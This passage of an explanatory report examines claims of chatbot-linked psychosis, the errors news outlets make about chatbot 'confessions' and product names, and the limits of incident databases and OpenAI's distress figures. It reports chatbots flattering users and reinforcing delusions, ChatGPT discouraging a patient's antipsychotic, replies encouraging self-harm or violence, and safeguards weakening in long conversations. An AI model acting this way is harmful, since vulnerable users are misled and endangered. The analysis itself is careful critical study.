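Several of these mechanisms may work together. In Dohnány and colleagues' account, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot, which tends to agree, treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more certain and writes the next message in stronger terms. The model bases its next reply on the conversation so far, including that message, so the reply becomes stronger as well. Meanwhile, the user may see less of friends who would have objected. The researchers expect this loop to be most dangerous for people who already tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence, as many people with psychosis do.

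The researchers tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee who had a set level of paranoia and was worried about an event at work. Another copy played the chatbot, with one of six personas that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model adapts to paranoid text, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't show whether a person would respond as the simulated employee did.

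Dohnány and colleagues took their name for the loop from *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic description a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic, and that a chatbot cannot be psychotic. This is a fair objection to the label, but it does little to undermine the loop itself, since Dohnány and colleagues say they use words such as "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand. The paper also makes a more serious objection, that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases were suffering from.

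If a person was already ill, the chatbot may have supplied little more than the subject matter of their delusions. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that people with psychosis have long built delusions around the media in their lives, including radio and television. They accept that a chatbot differs in one way, which is that it answers. *Characterizing the spiral* adopts a distinction between a chatbot that acts as a "catalyst", so that symptoms appear in a previously healthy person, and one that acts as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms. News stories tend to be about catalyst cases, but it is easier to support the claim that a chatbot amplified symptoms a person already had.

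*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to a London emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. He had taken a large dose of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had then slept for about five hours in six nights while talking at length to ChatGPT. Its replies in his transcript include "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." The transcript contains no sign that he had asked for this style of answer, although he could have done so in a chat that the doctors never saw.

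Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative. His recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed, because the hospital treated him with medication, sleep and psychological help at the same time as it barred him from ChatGPT. But the chatbot had discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency doctors prescribed. He refused it and told them that advice from a chatbot had influenced his decision. So there is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment, but very little that it made him ill.

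Causation is also hard to establish in other clinical cases. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother, and whose chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant. According to the case summary in *Characterizing the spiral*, she relapsed after returning to the chatbot, but she had also stopped taking antipsychotics. The review cautions that no reported case has established causation, and this includes cases where doctors had read the patients' transcripts.

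### Missed and unheeded warnings

A chatbot can fail someone in danger because the product does not detect the danger, or because it detects the danger but does not respond adequately. Reports often conflate these two failures, which require different fixes.

In August 2025, OpenAI gave an example of a warning sign that ChatGPT might miss. A user might cheerfully say that after two sleepless nights they feel invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise this as dangerous, and by responding with curiosity it could subtly reinforce the idea. The user's message contains no mention of death or self-harm that a filter could detect.

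Making detection more sensitive is hard because dangerous messages are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If a classifier caught 99% of those messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, then in a million messages it would catch 495 of the 500 that contain such signs, but it would also flag 9,995 harmless ones. About 19 of every 20 alarms would be false. Sending every alarm to a human would therefore require a great many reviewers, and interrupting every flagged conversation would mostly affect people who are in no danger.

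Company policy partly explains why warnings go unheeded. In August 2025 OpenAI sent conversations about plans to harm other people to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, so much depended on how the chatbot replied to a suicidal user.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. So in at least about a tenth of cases, it acknowledged the feelings but neither discouraged self-harm nor mentioned outside help. Better detection would not have fixed those replies, because the chatbot had already responded to the distress.

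According to the study's summary and chart, the chatbot encouraged the user in response to a third of the 82 messages about violence towards others. One passage in the text gives 17%, which may be a mistake because it is close to the chart's figure for replies that discouraged violence. A reporter could quote either figure and correctly cite the paper as the source.

Judging a reply is also harder than checking whether it includes a hotline number. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge whether particular responses were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Even when a chatbot is shown to have missed a warning, a better reply might not have saved the person. Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of failure occurred, because a transcript does not record whether a classifier flagged a risk.

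### Dangerous information

In this mechanism, a user asks for something dangerous, the chatbot provides it, and the user acts on it. A complete log can show whether the first two steps happened, which makes this the easiest one to check in a single case.

Shah and Morrin cite an earlier clinical report of a patient who became psychotic after swallowing bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is poisonous and can itself cause psychosis. This case has little in common with that of the man who thought his brain had been unboxed, though a headline writer might call both "AI psychosis." Making the chatbot less flattering would not help someone who had received bad chemical advice in a neutral tone.

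In other cases, a different failure leads a chatbot to give dangerous information. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, but its example of how safeguards degrade in long conversations is a chatbot that refuses at first and later complies. A filter that checks one message at a time will also let through a question that is alarming only because of earlier signs of distress.

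The last step is the weakest, because a person who got a fact from a chatbot might have found it in a library or on a website, and nobody can rerun the event without the chatbot. The argument for causation is stronger where the chatbot volunteered the information, corrected a user's plan, or talked the user out of a safer course, as with the olanzapine. The 47% figure from the sycophancy study is not evidence on this point, since endorsing a harmful act is different from explaining how to do it.

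### The dispute over engagement

Many critics believe that companies design chatbots to keep people talking, and that this causes their other faults. OpenAI denies that it does this. "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention," it wrote in August 2025, adding that it cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. It pointed out that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions.

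In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that when it tries a new model on a small group of users, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and "usage patterns". It did not explain which patterns it measured or how much they counted. Favourable results from such a trial persuaded the company to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update. This account shows that OpenAI considered usage when judging whether a model was good enough to release. It does not show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations, since frequent use may simply mean that people find a product useful.

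Research on users fits a milder version of the charge, in which companies reward chatbots for winning users' approval, and longer use is a side effect. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because people prefer it and return to it. However, their participants only said they intended to return, and the researchers did not check whether they did.

In the 19 chat logs, conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, even after accounting for how far the conversation had already gone. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* treats this as a sign that such messages may lead to excessive use, whether or not companies intend it. The user's existing absorption in the chatbot could also explain the correlation, because someone already absorbed is more likely both to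 declare love and to keep typing.

The same paper cites research that found companion apps gave emotionally manipulative replies when users tried to leave. That is better evidence of a design that holds people's attention, but it doesn't necessarily apply to ChatGPT. There is also some doubt about whether chatbots cause the harm. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly in a small group of very isolated people, who may have turned to the chatbot because they were lonely.

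A company's intent matters in court and to the public. It matters less to an engineer, because a model that has learned to please can hold someone's attention for hours even if nobody set time spent as a goal. But intent does affect the repair. If usage figures influence training or release decisions, a pop-up that suggests a break will not be enough, and the company has to change how it makes those decisions.

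### Mechanisms and repairs

The ratings below separate evidence that the behaviour occurs from evidence that it has led to serious harm, such as delusions or death.

| Mechanism | Evidence that it occurs | Evidence of serious injury | Repair that would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Strong: experiments, real conversations and OpenAI's account | Weak: experiments cover only everyday conflicts | Change the training scores; test for sycophancy before release |
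| Long-conversation degradation | Moderate: OpenAI's admission, but few tests isolate length | Weak | Train and test on long conversations; reassess risk as they grow |
| Memory and personalisation | Weak for saved memory | Very weak | Limit which beliefs carry over; keep notes about safety |
| Persona and role-play | Moderate to strong: real chat logs | Weak: no comparison group | Stop personas from overriding safety rules; leave the role in a crisis |
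| Missed crisis signals | Strong: OpenAI's admission | Uncertain: a better reply might not have helped | Improve detection, including across messages and chats |
| Unheeded crisis signals | Moderate: real chat logs | Uncertain, for the same reason | Train better replies; adopt a crisis protocol that can bring in a person |
| Dangerous information | Strong in cases with a full log | Varies: strongest where the chatbot volunteered it | Refuse or filter requests in the light of the whole conversation |
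| Design for engagement | Weak for deliberate design in assistants; moderate for a side effect of seeking approval | Weak | Remove usage from training and release decisions; let outsiders inspect the measures |

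## Which technical errors recur in the reporting?

A story that misdescribes a chatbot can point readers to the wrong fix. Reporters have made three kinds of technical error that outsiders can check from the record. They have treated a chatbot's statements about itself as reliable evidence, named the wrong product, and used the popular term "AI psychosis" as if it were a diagnosis. Nobody has counted these errors, so it is unclear which is most common.

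### Chatbot "confessions"

A prominent example is The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025). Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man in Wisconsin, asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. It told him the theory was sound and, when he later asked whether he was unwell, said he was fine. He went into hospital twice in May 2025 with manic episodes. His mother read his chat log, found hundreds of pages of flattery, and typed "please self-report what went wrong." ChatGPT replied that it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode, and that it had "blurred the line between imaginative role-play and reality". The newspaper called this an admission and listed the "self-report" among its sources, alongside interviews and a full review of the log from 1 May onwards.

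A person's admission counts as evidence because the person knows what they did and usually has a reason to hide it. Neither is true of a chatbot. The model processed the mother's question as more text and generated a likely reply. Her question also assumed that something had gone wrong, and a model that tends to agree with users is likely to accept that assumption.

The blog AI Weirdness demonstrated this by asking ChatGPT to apologise for things it had never done. In a conversation with no history, the blogger claimed that ChatGPT had urged a start-up to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT apologised for having relied on "superficial traits" such as charisma and height. The model may have been playing along with an obvious joke, so a more ordinary test is better evidence. The blogger complained that ChatGPT had recommended planting radishes too late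 in the season. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it offered reasons for the supposed recommendation and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. That promise was empty, because a conversation does not retrain the model. At most, the product's memory might carry a note into the same user's later chats.

These tests show that ChatGPT will confess without evidence, but a confession may still be true. Irwin's mother apparently asked her question in her son's chat, since the reply referred to what he had shared. If so, the model had the conversation as input and could summarise it. Its statement that it had matched his "tone and intensity" may well be right, and the reporters could check it against the log. But the log doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model or whether a safety classifier flagged the conversation. ChatGPT also wrote that it had neglected a "higher duty to stabilize,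 protect and gently guide" him. This sounds like an internal rule, but nothing in the article confirms that one existed.

Nobody can tell whether an AI's explanation of its own answer is correct without other evidence, and a reporter who has that evidence doesn't need the explanation. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, warns that asking for such an explanation will "guarantee a lie". This is too strong, because an invented explanation can happen to be correct, and a lie requires an intention to deceive.

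ChatGPT also wrote in the confession that it should have regularly reminded Irwin that it was a language model without beliefs, feelings or consciousness. Such reminders, known as non-human disclosure, would probably have done little for him. Irwin had used ChatGPT for years, mostly for IT problems, and presumably knew it was a machine. The danger was that he trusted what it told him about his physics and his health. When he asked if he was unwell, it replied, "No. Not by any clinical standard." A reminder that a machine had written this would not have corrected it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery influenced people's judgement just as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a person.

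Based on the log, other repairs seem appropriate, such as training the model to be less sycophantic and to recognise the signs of mania. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it was already training ChatGPT to recognise distress. The article is also careful to date Irwin's worst conversations to May, after OpenAI had announced the withdrawal of its sycophantic April update, so withdrawing that update was evidently not enough. The copy of the article in the AI Incident Database has no correction to the word "admitted", though such copies may not include later changes.

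A generated confession can also mislead readers about what a company has done. In early January 2026, newspapers reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had produced sexualised images of women and children on the social network X. This harm differs from suicide or delusion, but the reporting error is the same. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collected headlines that attributed statements to Grok. Newsweek wrote that Grok "Apologizes", Reuters began its headline with "Grok says safeguard lapses led to" the images, and CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) adds the Daily Beast.

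Grok wrote an apology because a user had asked it to. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies." The headlines gave readers the impression that xAI had found the fault and begun to repair it, but there was no evidence that it had done either. Musk later restricted Grok, according to Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS, but only after worldwide outrage that led some countries to ban it. The restrictions therefore don't show that the generated promise reflected any plan at xAI.

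"Safeguard lapses" is also a technical explanation, and it may be wrong. It implies that a filter that normally works has failed and needs restoring. But according to The Present Age, xAI deliberately built Grok to be less restricted than its competitors, and in summer 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" that permits sexually suggestive content. If the images resulted from that policy, xAI would need to change what it allows, not just restore a filter. The Present Age records no correction by any of these outlets, though it notes that Engadget put "apology" in quotation marks.

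### The wrong system named

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive exchanges with a chatbot called Eliza. He had turned to it with his fears about the environment, and his widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations. The article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), described Eliza, in translation, as using "ChatGPT technology". The Brussels Times then named ChatGPT in its headline, *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), but the article's text identifies the model as GPT-J, an open-source model developed by the research group EleutherAI.

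The man had been using Eliza, a persona on the Chai app, not ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) correctly identified Eliza's developer as Chai Research. Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-source model that anyone can download, modify and build a product on, so OpenAI had no control over how Eliza behaved.

La Libre's wording is partly defensible, because "ChatGPT technology" could loosely mean a language model of the same general kind. ChatGPT was only four months old and was probably the one chatbot most readers had heard of. The Brussels Times' headline can't be read that way. The article's address on the newspaper's own website still contains ChatGPT's name, but addresses often stay the same when an editor changes a headline, so this doesn't show whether the newspaper corrected it.

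A reader who believed the headline might have demanded that OpenAI change ChatGPT, which would not have protected anyone using Chai. According to *Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband’s Suicide*, Chai co-founder William Beauchamp said that the app would now show a helpful text beneath any discussion of something unsafe, as Instagram and Twitter did. This addressed a missed crisis signal but didn't necessarily change the persona's replies, so a user could still receive a harmful message with the notice below it.

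The confusion also spread to an official catalogue, the OECD's incident monitor. In its entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), the summary, labelled as AI-generated, names GPT-J, while the explanation below it refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot". A legislator's assistant could copy either version. But politicians don't always depend on the press. The man's family had spoken directly to Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, the week before The Brussels Times published its article.

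### "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis

*Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*, an article by Landymore for the technology site Futurism, describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of thousands of ChatGPT conversations. The newspaper found dozens in which the chatbot encouraged delusional ideas. The conversations contain bizarre claims about aliens and the Antichrist, but they can't establish that ChatGPT coaxed anyone into psychosis, because clinicians diagnose psychosis by assessing the person. A user might already have been ill, or might have been writing fiction. "Leaked" is also doubtful, since the article calls the conversations "public chats".

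The label "AI psychosis" can hide a more useful diagnosis. Irwin's doctors found a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms, including delusions of grandeur. He said he was hardly sleeping or eating at the time. If engineers tried to prevent "AI psychosis" by detecting implausible beliefs, the system might catch a user who claims to have bent time, but it would probably miss a manic user whose plans sounded normal, like the sleepless driver in OpenAI's example. Detecting mania would also require attention to sleep, energy and risky plans.

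Researchers disagree about whether "AI psychosis" should become a recognised condition. *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, by two philosophers, argues that it should not, because the term groups people by what their delusions are about. The paper borrows the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. A person convinced that the neighbours are spying may have delusional disorder, schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, and these may need different treatments. Similarly, a belief that a chatbot is divine could occur in several illnesses. Delusions of persecution, romance and special mission are much older than chatbots.

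The term has also come to cover cases with little in common. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* lists the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine among the well-known cases to which people commonly apply it. The Raine family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", which does not imply that their son had lost touch with reality. The paper also criticises a 2025 definition that covered any worsening of "psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI. Someone with an anxiety disorder whose worry and insomnia got worse after such use would fit that definition, even if they knew that the worry was a symptom.

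The lead researcher behind that definition has since narrowed it. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) restrict it to the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms. They prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it describes an association without asserting a cause. They give arguments for and against treating it as a distinct clinical category but don't take a side.

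One practical argument they give for recognition is that doctors are more likely to ask about a problem that has a name, as may have happened after the World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases in 2018. Common criteria would also let researchers compare cases and let regulators record them, as they do the side effects of medicines. Recognition might also put pressure on companies to take the harm seriously.

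Another argument for a separate category is that the cases look unusual in ways that go beyond a chatbot's ability to answer, which radios and televisions lack. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, some people in the reported cases withdrew from family and friends while socialising intensely with a chatbot, whereas a person with schizophrenia may lose interest in company altogether. Some chatbot users also willingly handed over their decisions, while some people with psychosis feel that an outside force controls their thoughts. The argument depends on these patterns holding up in clinical studies. So far, the comparison relies on media stories and a few case reports, and nobody has validated it.

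In another review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) interpret much the same evidence differently. They think the cases more closely resemble schizophrenia, partly because users withdraw socially. This seems to conflict with Au Yeung and colleagues' view that users redirect their social life towards the chatbot. News reports seldom include a full psychiatric assessment, so they can't settle the question.

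Tong and colleagues also prefer the term "AI-induced psychosis", which they say has "greater etiological precision", meaning that it identifies the cause more exactly. Yet they say they don't mean "induced" as a claim about causation. These claims are hard to reconcile, and a journalist who borrows the term will probably leave out the explanation. Their list of possible explanations is more useful than the name. A person may have a psychotic illness and build delusions around a chatbot, or become psychotic under stress that AI use helped to create. Others may hold strange ideas without being psychotic, or have a mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions about AI. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that existing reports aren't enough to reliably distinguish between these possibilities.

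Au Yeung and colleagues give further reasons for caution about the label. Existing diagnoses may be adequate, with heavy chatbot use recorded as a contributing factor, as other stresses are. The label may add to stigma and draw attention away from other harms, such as a chatbot that supports an eating disorder. If widely publicised, it can also change how patients understand themselves, because they may interpret their experiences through a term they first met online or heard from a chatbot.

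The case against a new diagnosis is currently stronger. Doctors can ask about chatbot use, and regulators can record cases, without one. For news reports, "AI-associated delusions" remains the safer term where there is evidence of delusions. It would also help readers avoid misinterpreting statistics. As Au Yeung and colleagues point out, OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania doesn't measure how many have AI-associated delusions.

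### When plain verbs are fair

Critics of personification can overcorrect. Reporters need some way to describe what a chatbot outputs, yet The Present Age insists that Grok "didn't say anything". "ChatGPT told Jacob Irwin he had achieved the ability to bend time" is clear, and reporters can confirm it from the chat log. Few readers will take "told" to mean that ChatGPT believed the claim. Avoiding the verb could even make it less clear which product was responsible.

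A verb is fair if the available evidence could support what it implies.

| Verb | What it implies | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote, replied, told | The words appeared in the chatbot's output | The log |
| Encouraged, validated | The words supported a belief or an action | The log, read in context |
| Admitted, apologised | The speaker knows what happened and accepts responsibility | A statement from the company, but not text from the chatbot |
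| Coaxed, manipulated | The words served an aim | Records of the product's design and training |
| Caused | The harm would not have happened otherwise | Medical and personal evidence as well as the log |

What "encouraged" means depends on the context, as the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg shows. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* reports that Soelberg, a former technology executive, killed his mother and himself in 2025 after ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed his belief that she was poisoning him. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. Wall Street Journal reporters checked this against his public chats, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and found that the chatbot had suggested contacting emergency services in connection with his claim that he had been poisoned. OpenAI's statement was accurate but incomplete, because that advice could have reinforced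 his delusion. The reporters were also careful about the mechanism, writing that Soelberg "appeared" to have used ChatGPT's memory.

The newspaper that treated a generated reply as an admission also did careful work with logs. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* names the newspaper's chatbot series as a finalist and credits it with revealing that the risk of delusion increased the longer people talked to a chatbot. The logs are evidence of that association, but not proof that length alone raised the risk.

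Reporters also have less evidence than the companies, which hold the classifier results and the training records. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the ChatGPT conversations of a user named Brooks. He concluded that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting that ChatGPT was "over-validating" Brooks, but that they were disconnected from its other safety systems (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, the repair would be to make those systems act on the classifiers' results, and a journalist with only the transcript would have had little chance of discovering that.

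Brooks had also reported the problem to OpenAI several times and sent excerpts from his chats. According to Adler, the support team's replies were mostly generic or misdirected, and included advice on personalisation settings. Press errors can't explain why OpenAI directed him to the wrong part of the product, because he had described the problem to the company himself.

But a company's silence does not justify using generated text in its place. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, told User Mag that he had some sympathy for reporters who asked xAI for comment, received an insult and had only Grok's reply to quote. User Mag compares quoting that reply to quoting Google's search results as an official statement from Google. The Present Age proposes treating the company's refusal to answer as the main story instead. The reporters could also have printed Grok's text as an example of its output,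 along with the prompt that produced it.

### Guidance for journalists

Newsrooms had advice on this problem long before the Irwin and Grok headlines. The Associated Press is an American news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms follow. In its entry on ChatGPT, reproduced in PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules for ChatGPT, “Woke” and More* (2023), it tells journalists not to attribute human characteristics to such tools because they have no thoughts or feelings. Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, adds that reporters should avoid using gendered pronouns for them and remember that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims.

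"Admitted" and "apologised" clearly conflict with this advice. "Told" is less clear, but the agency apparently accepts some ordinary verbs, since its ChatGPT entry uses "responds" to describe how the program answers questions. Its rules apply only to its own journalists and the newsrooms that choose to adopt them.

Guidance from health journalists is less consistent. In September 2025 the Association of Health Care Journalists advertised a training session on covering chatbots responsibly. The notice, *AI chatbots and mental health* (2025), stated as fact that some people had "developed AI-related psychosis", a phrase that gives a diagnosis and suggests a cause.

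The association also published an interview with Rebecca Ruiz, a reporter at the news site Mashable. Blum's *AI psychosis* describes how Ruiz tried to explain the condition without sensationalism or stigma. She wanted readers to know that heavy chatbot use would not suddenly give them schizophrenia, and that experts don't believe AI itself causes psychosis. The second point helps correct alarming headlines but goes slightly too far. Au Yeung and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot can trigger psychosis in someone with no history of mental illness, so it would be more accurate to say that nobody has shown it can.

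In its latest guidelines, published in June 2026, Samaritans warns journalists that repeating the "triggers" witnesses suggest at an inquest can oversimplify a death. The guidelines do not mention chatbots, but repeating the claims in a complaint against a chatbot company carries the same risk, since the plaintiff's lawyers write the complaint to show that the company contributed to the harm.

Reporters could also borrow a method from psychiatry. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that doctors take a "technological history" from patients, much as they already ask about drugs. Doctors would ask which systems the patient used, when and for how long, and whether this disrupted their sleep. They would also ask whether the patient believed the chatbot was sentient, whether its replies had influenced important decisions, and what happened when the patient stopped using it. With the patient's consent,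 they could read the transcripts.

A journalist would also need to ask about the model's version and the user's saved memories and custom instructions. The user, or a relative with access to the account, may be able to find the memories and instructions in its settings, although those settings may have changed since the conversation. The company may be the only one that knows exactly which version of the model answered on a particular day.

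## What do incident databases and company data show that the news does not?

News stories describe individual cases, so they can't show how often chatbots respond badly to people in distress, or whether the chatbots are improving. Incident databases collect many cases, and companies can study millions of conversations that no reporter will read. But two of the best-known databases draw mainly on news articles. The figures OpenAI published in October 2025 come from its own records, but some readers have mistaken them for a count of people ChatGPT harmed.

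### How the databases collect incidents

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database. Most submissions are news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. An editor attaches each submission to a record of the event it describes, so ten articles about one death should produce one incident with ten reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, so coverage depends heavily on what a small group of people read.

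The editors of the AI Incident Database work from published sources and do not investigate the events themselves. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) instructs them to consider whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. It also ranks court filings and official reports above news stories, and calls for "allegedly" or "reportedly" where a claim is unproven. An entry may therefore be more careful than the articles it cites, but it contains no independent evidence about what happened.

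The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two OpenAI models sort the AI-related groups into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated events. A third writes a title and summary from three of the articles, preferably from highly ranked outlets. The software then merges the new entry with any existing ones it finds about the same event.

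The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. A chatbot-linked death may return to the news months later if the family sues, so one death can produce several entries. The software writes each summary when it creates the entry, so a newspaper's later correction may never reach the summary. The OECD says it "does not independently verify" the information. This process may explain why its entry on the Belgian man's death names GPT-J in one place and ChatGPT in another.

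Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor. By 5 December, the OECD total had reached about 19,660. These totals are a poor measure of how much harm AI does. TIME attributed part of the AI Incident Database's recent growth to increased media coverage, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The totals also depend on where editors look. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents between February and April, including older events that an editor found by searching Balkan and other south-eastern European news.

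### Counting the entries

Mengesha and colleagues tested what the databases could show about American users who seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many conversations a year a chatbot encourages those thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. They had a language model compare the entries in the AI Incident Database with this question, which produced two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

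Both matches for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three were safety tests that produced harmful replies. The other three were composite entries, which describe a pattern or group of events. The language model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered. Its estimates totalled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite entries accounted for almost all of the increase.

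One of those two, which appears to be the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, concerned OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The entry lists ChatGPT users among the people OpenAI's system allegedly harmed. But OpenAI had estimated how many users were in distress, whether or not ChatGPT had caused it or answered them badly. The entry also mentions families who blame ChatGPT for severe psychological harm, but the "hundreds of thousands" of users in its description come from OpenAI's estimate. Atherton and McGregor's guide, which is newer than the entry, says that studies reporting only a pattern should go in a separate category of "issues".

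The third composite was based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI. The AI Incident Database covers that warning in *Incident 951*, which mentions the suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had reportedly been talking to an "AI therapist". An editor's note identifies him as Sewell Setzer III and adds that the initial reporting focused on a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. Both accounts could be true, since one user can talk to several characters. But a legislator who read only the description might propose banning chatbots from posing as therapists, which would do nothing about the fantasy character. Setzer's death also has its own entry, so anyone counting entries could count it twice.

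Matches in the OECD monitor rose nearly tenfold, from eight for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, the number of individual cases rose only from one to three. One composite, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents in Therapy* (2025), has an AI-generated summary that mentions suicide, homicide and "AI-induced psychosis" without identifying anyone.

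Mengesha and colleagues treat the database counts as a lower bound on the true amount of harm. This holds only if the recorded allegations are true and the entries describe the harm in question. The researchers also say that the counts point in the same direction as their own, much larger estimate of harmful conversations. But under their published procedure, analysts should draw no conclusion about a trend if either period has fewer than three matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024.

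The databases are more useful for finding cases and comparing sources than for measuring trends. They also over-represent dramatic events reported in English. Someone who gradually becomes delusional, loses a job and never speaks to a reporter or lawyer will probably not appear in either.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Company data can include people whose cases never reach the news. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users.

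OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed descriptions of the signs of each problem, asking outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and looking for those signs in real conversations. Its detection system misses some people in distress and flags others who are not.

False alarms can inflate OpenAI's estimates. A system that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% from false alarms alone, most of the 0.07% OpenAI estimated for psychosis or mania. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates or say whether it had corrected the estimates for false alarms. It warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved.

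Even perfect detection would show only how common these signs are among users. Some people were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT. Some may have turned to it because they had nobody else to tell, and some may have found help through it. To estimate how much harm ChatGPT caused, researchers would need to know how these people would have fared without it. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give yearly totals, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

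WIRED's article on the estimates, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, quotes OpenAI's wording accurately. But it introduces the figures by saying that until then there had been no robust data on how widespread "AI psychosis" might be, so readers could easily mistake 0.07% for its prevalence. The figure includes people whose mania had nothing to do with a chatbot. It may also leave out people with isolated delusions, which OpenAI classes as a less severe sign, even though some of those delusions may be associated with AI.

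OpenAI also reported how ChatGPT's replies changed after an update on 3 October 2025. For suicide and self-harm, it used several measures with different baselines.

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in real use that fell short of its standards | GPT-5, August 2025 | 65% fewer |
| Replies to difficult conversations that clinicians judged undesirable | GPT-4o | 52% fewer |
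| Replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations that met its standards, according to automated grading | GPT-5, August 2025 | Up from 77% to 91% |
| Replies without prohibited content in tests on self-harm intent | GPT-5, August 2025 | Up from 87.4% to 93.3% |
| Replies without prohibited content in tests on self-harm instructions | GPT-5, August 2025 | Up from 80.5% to 89.0% |

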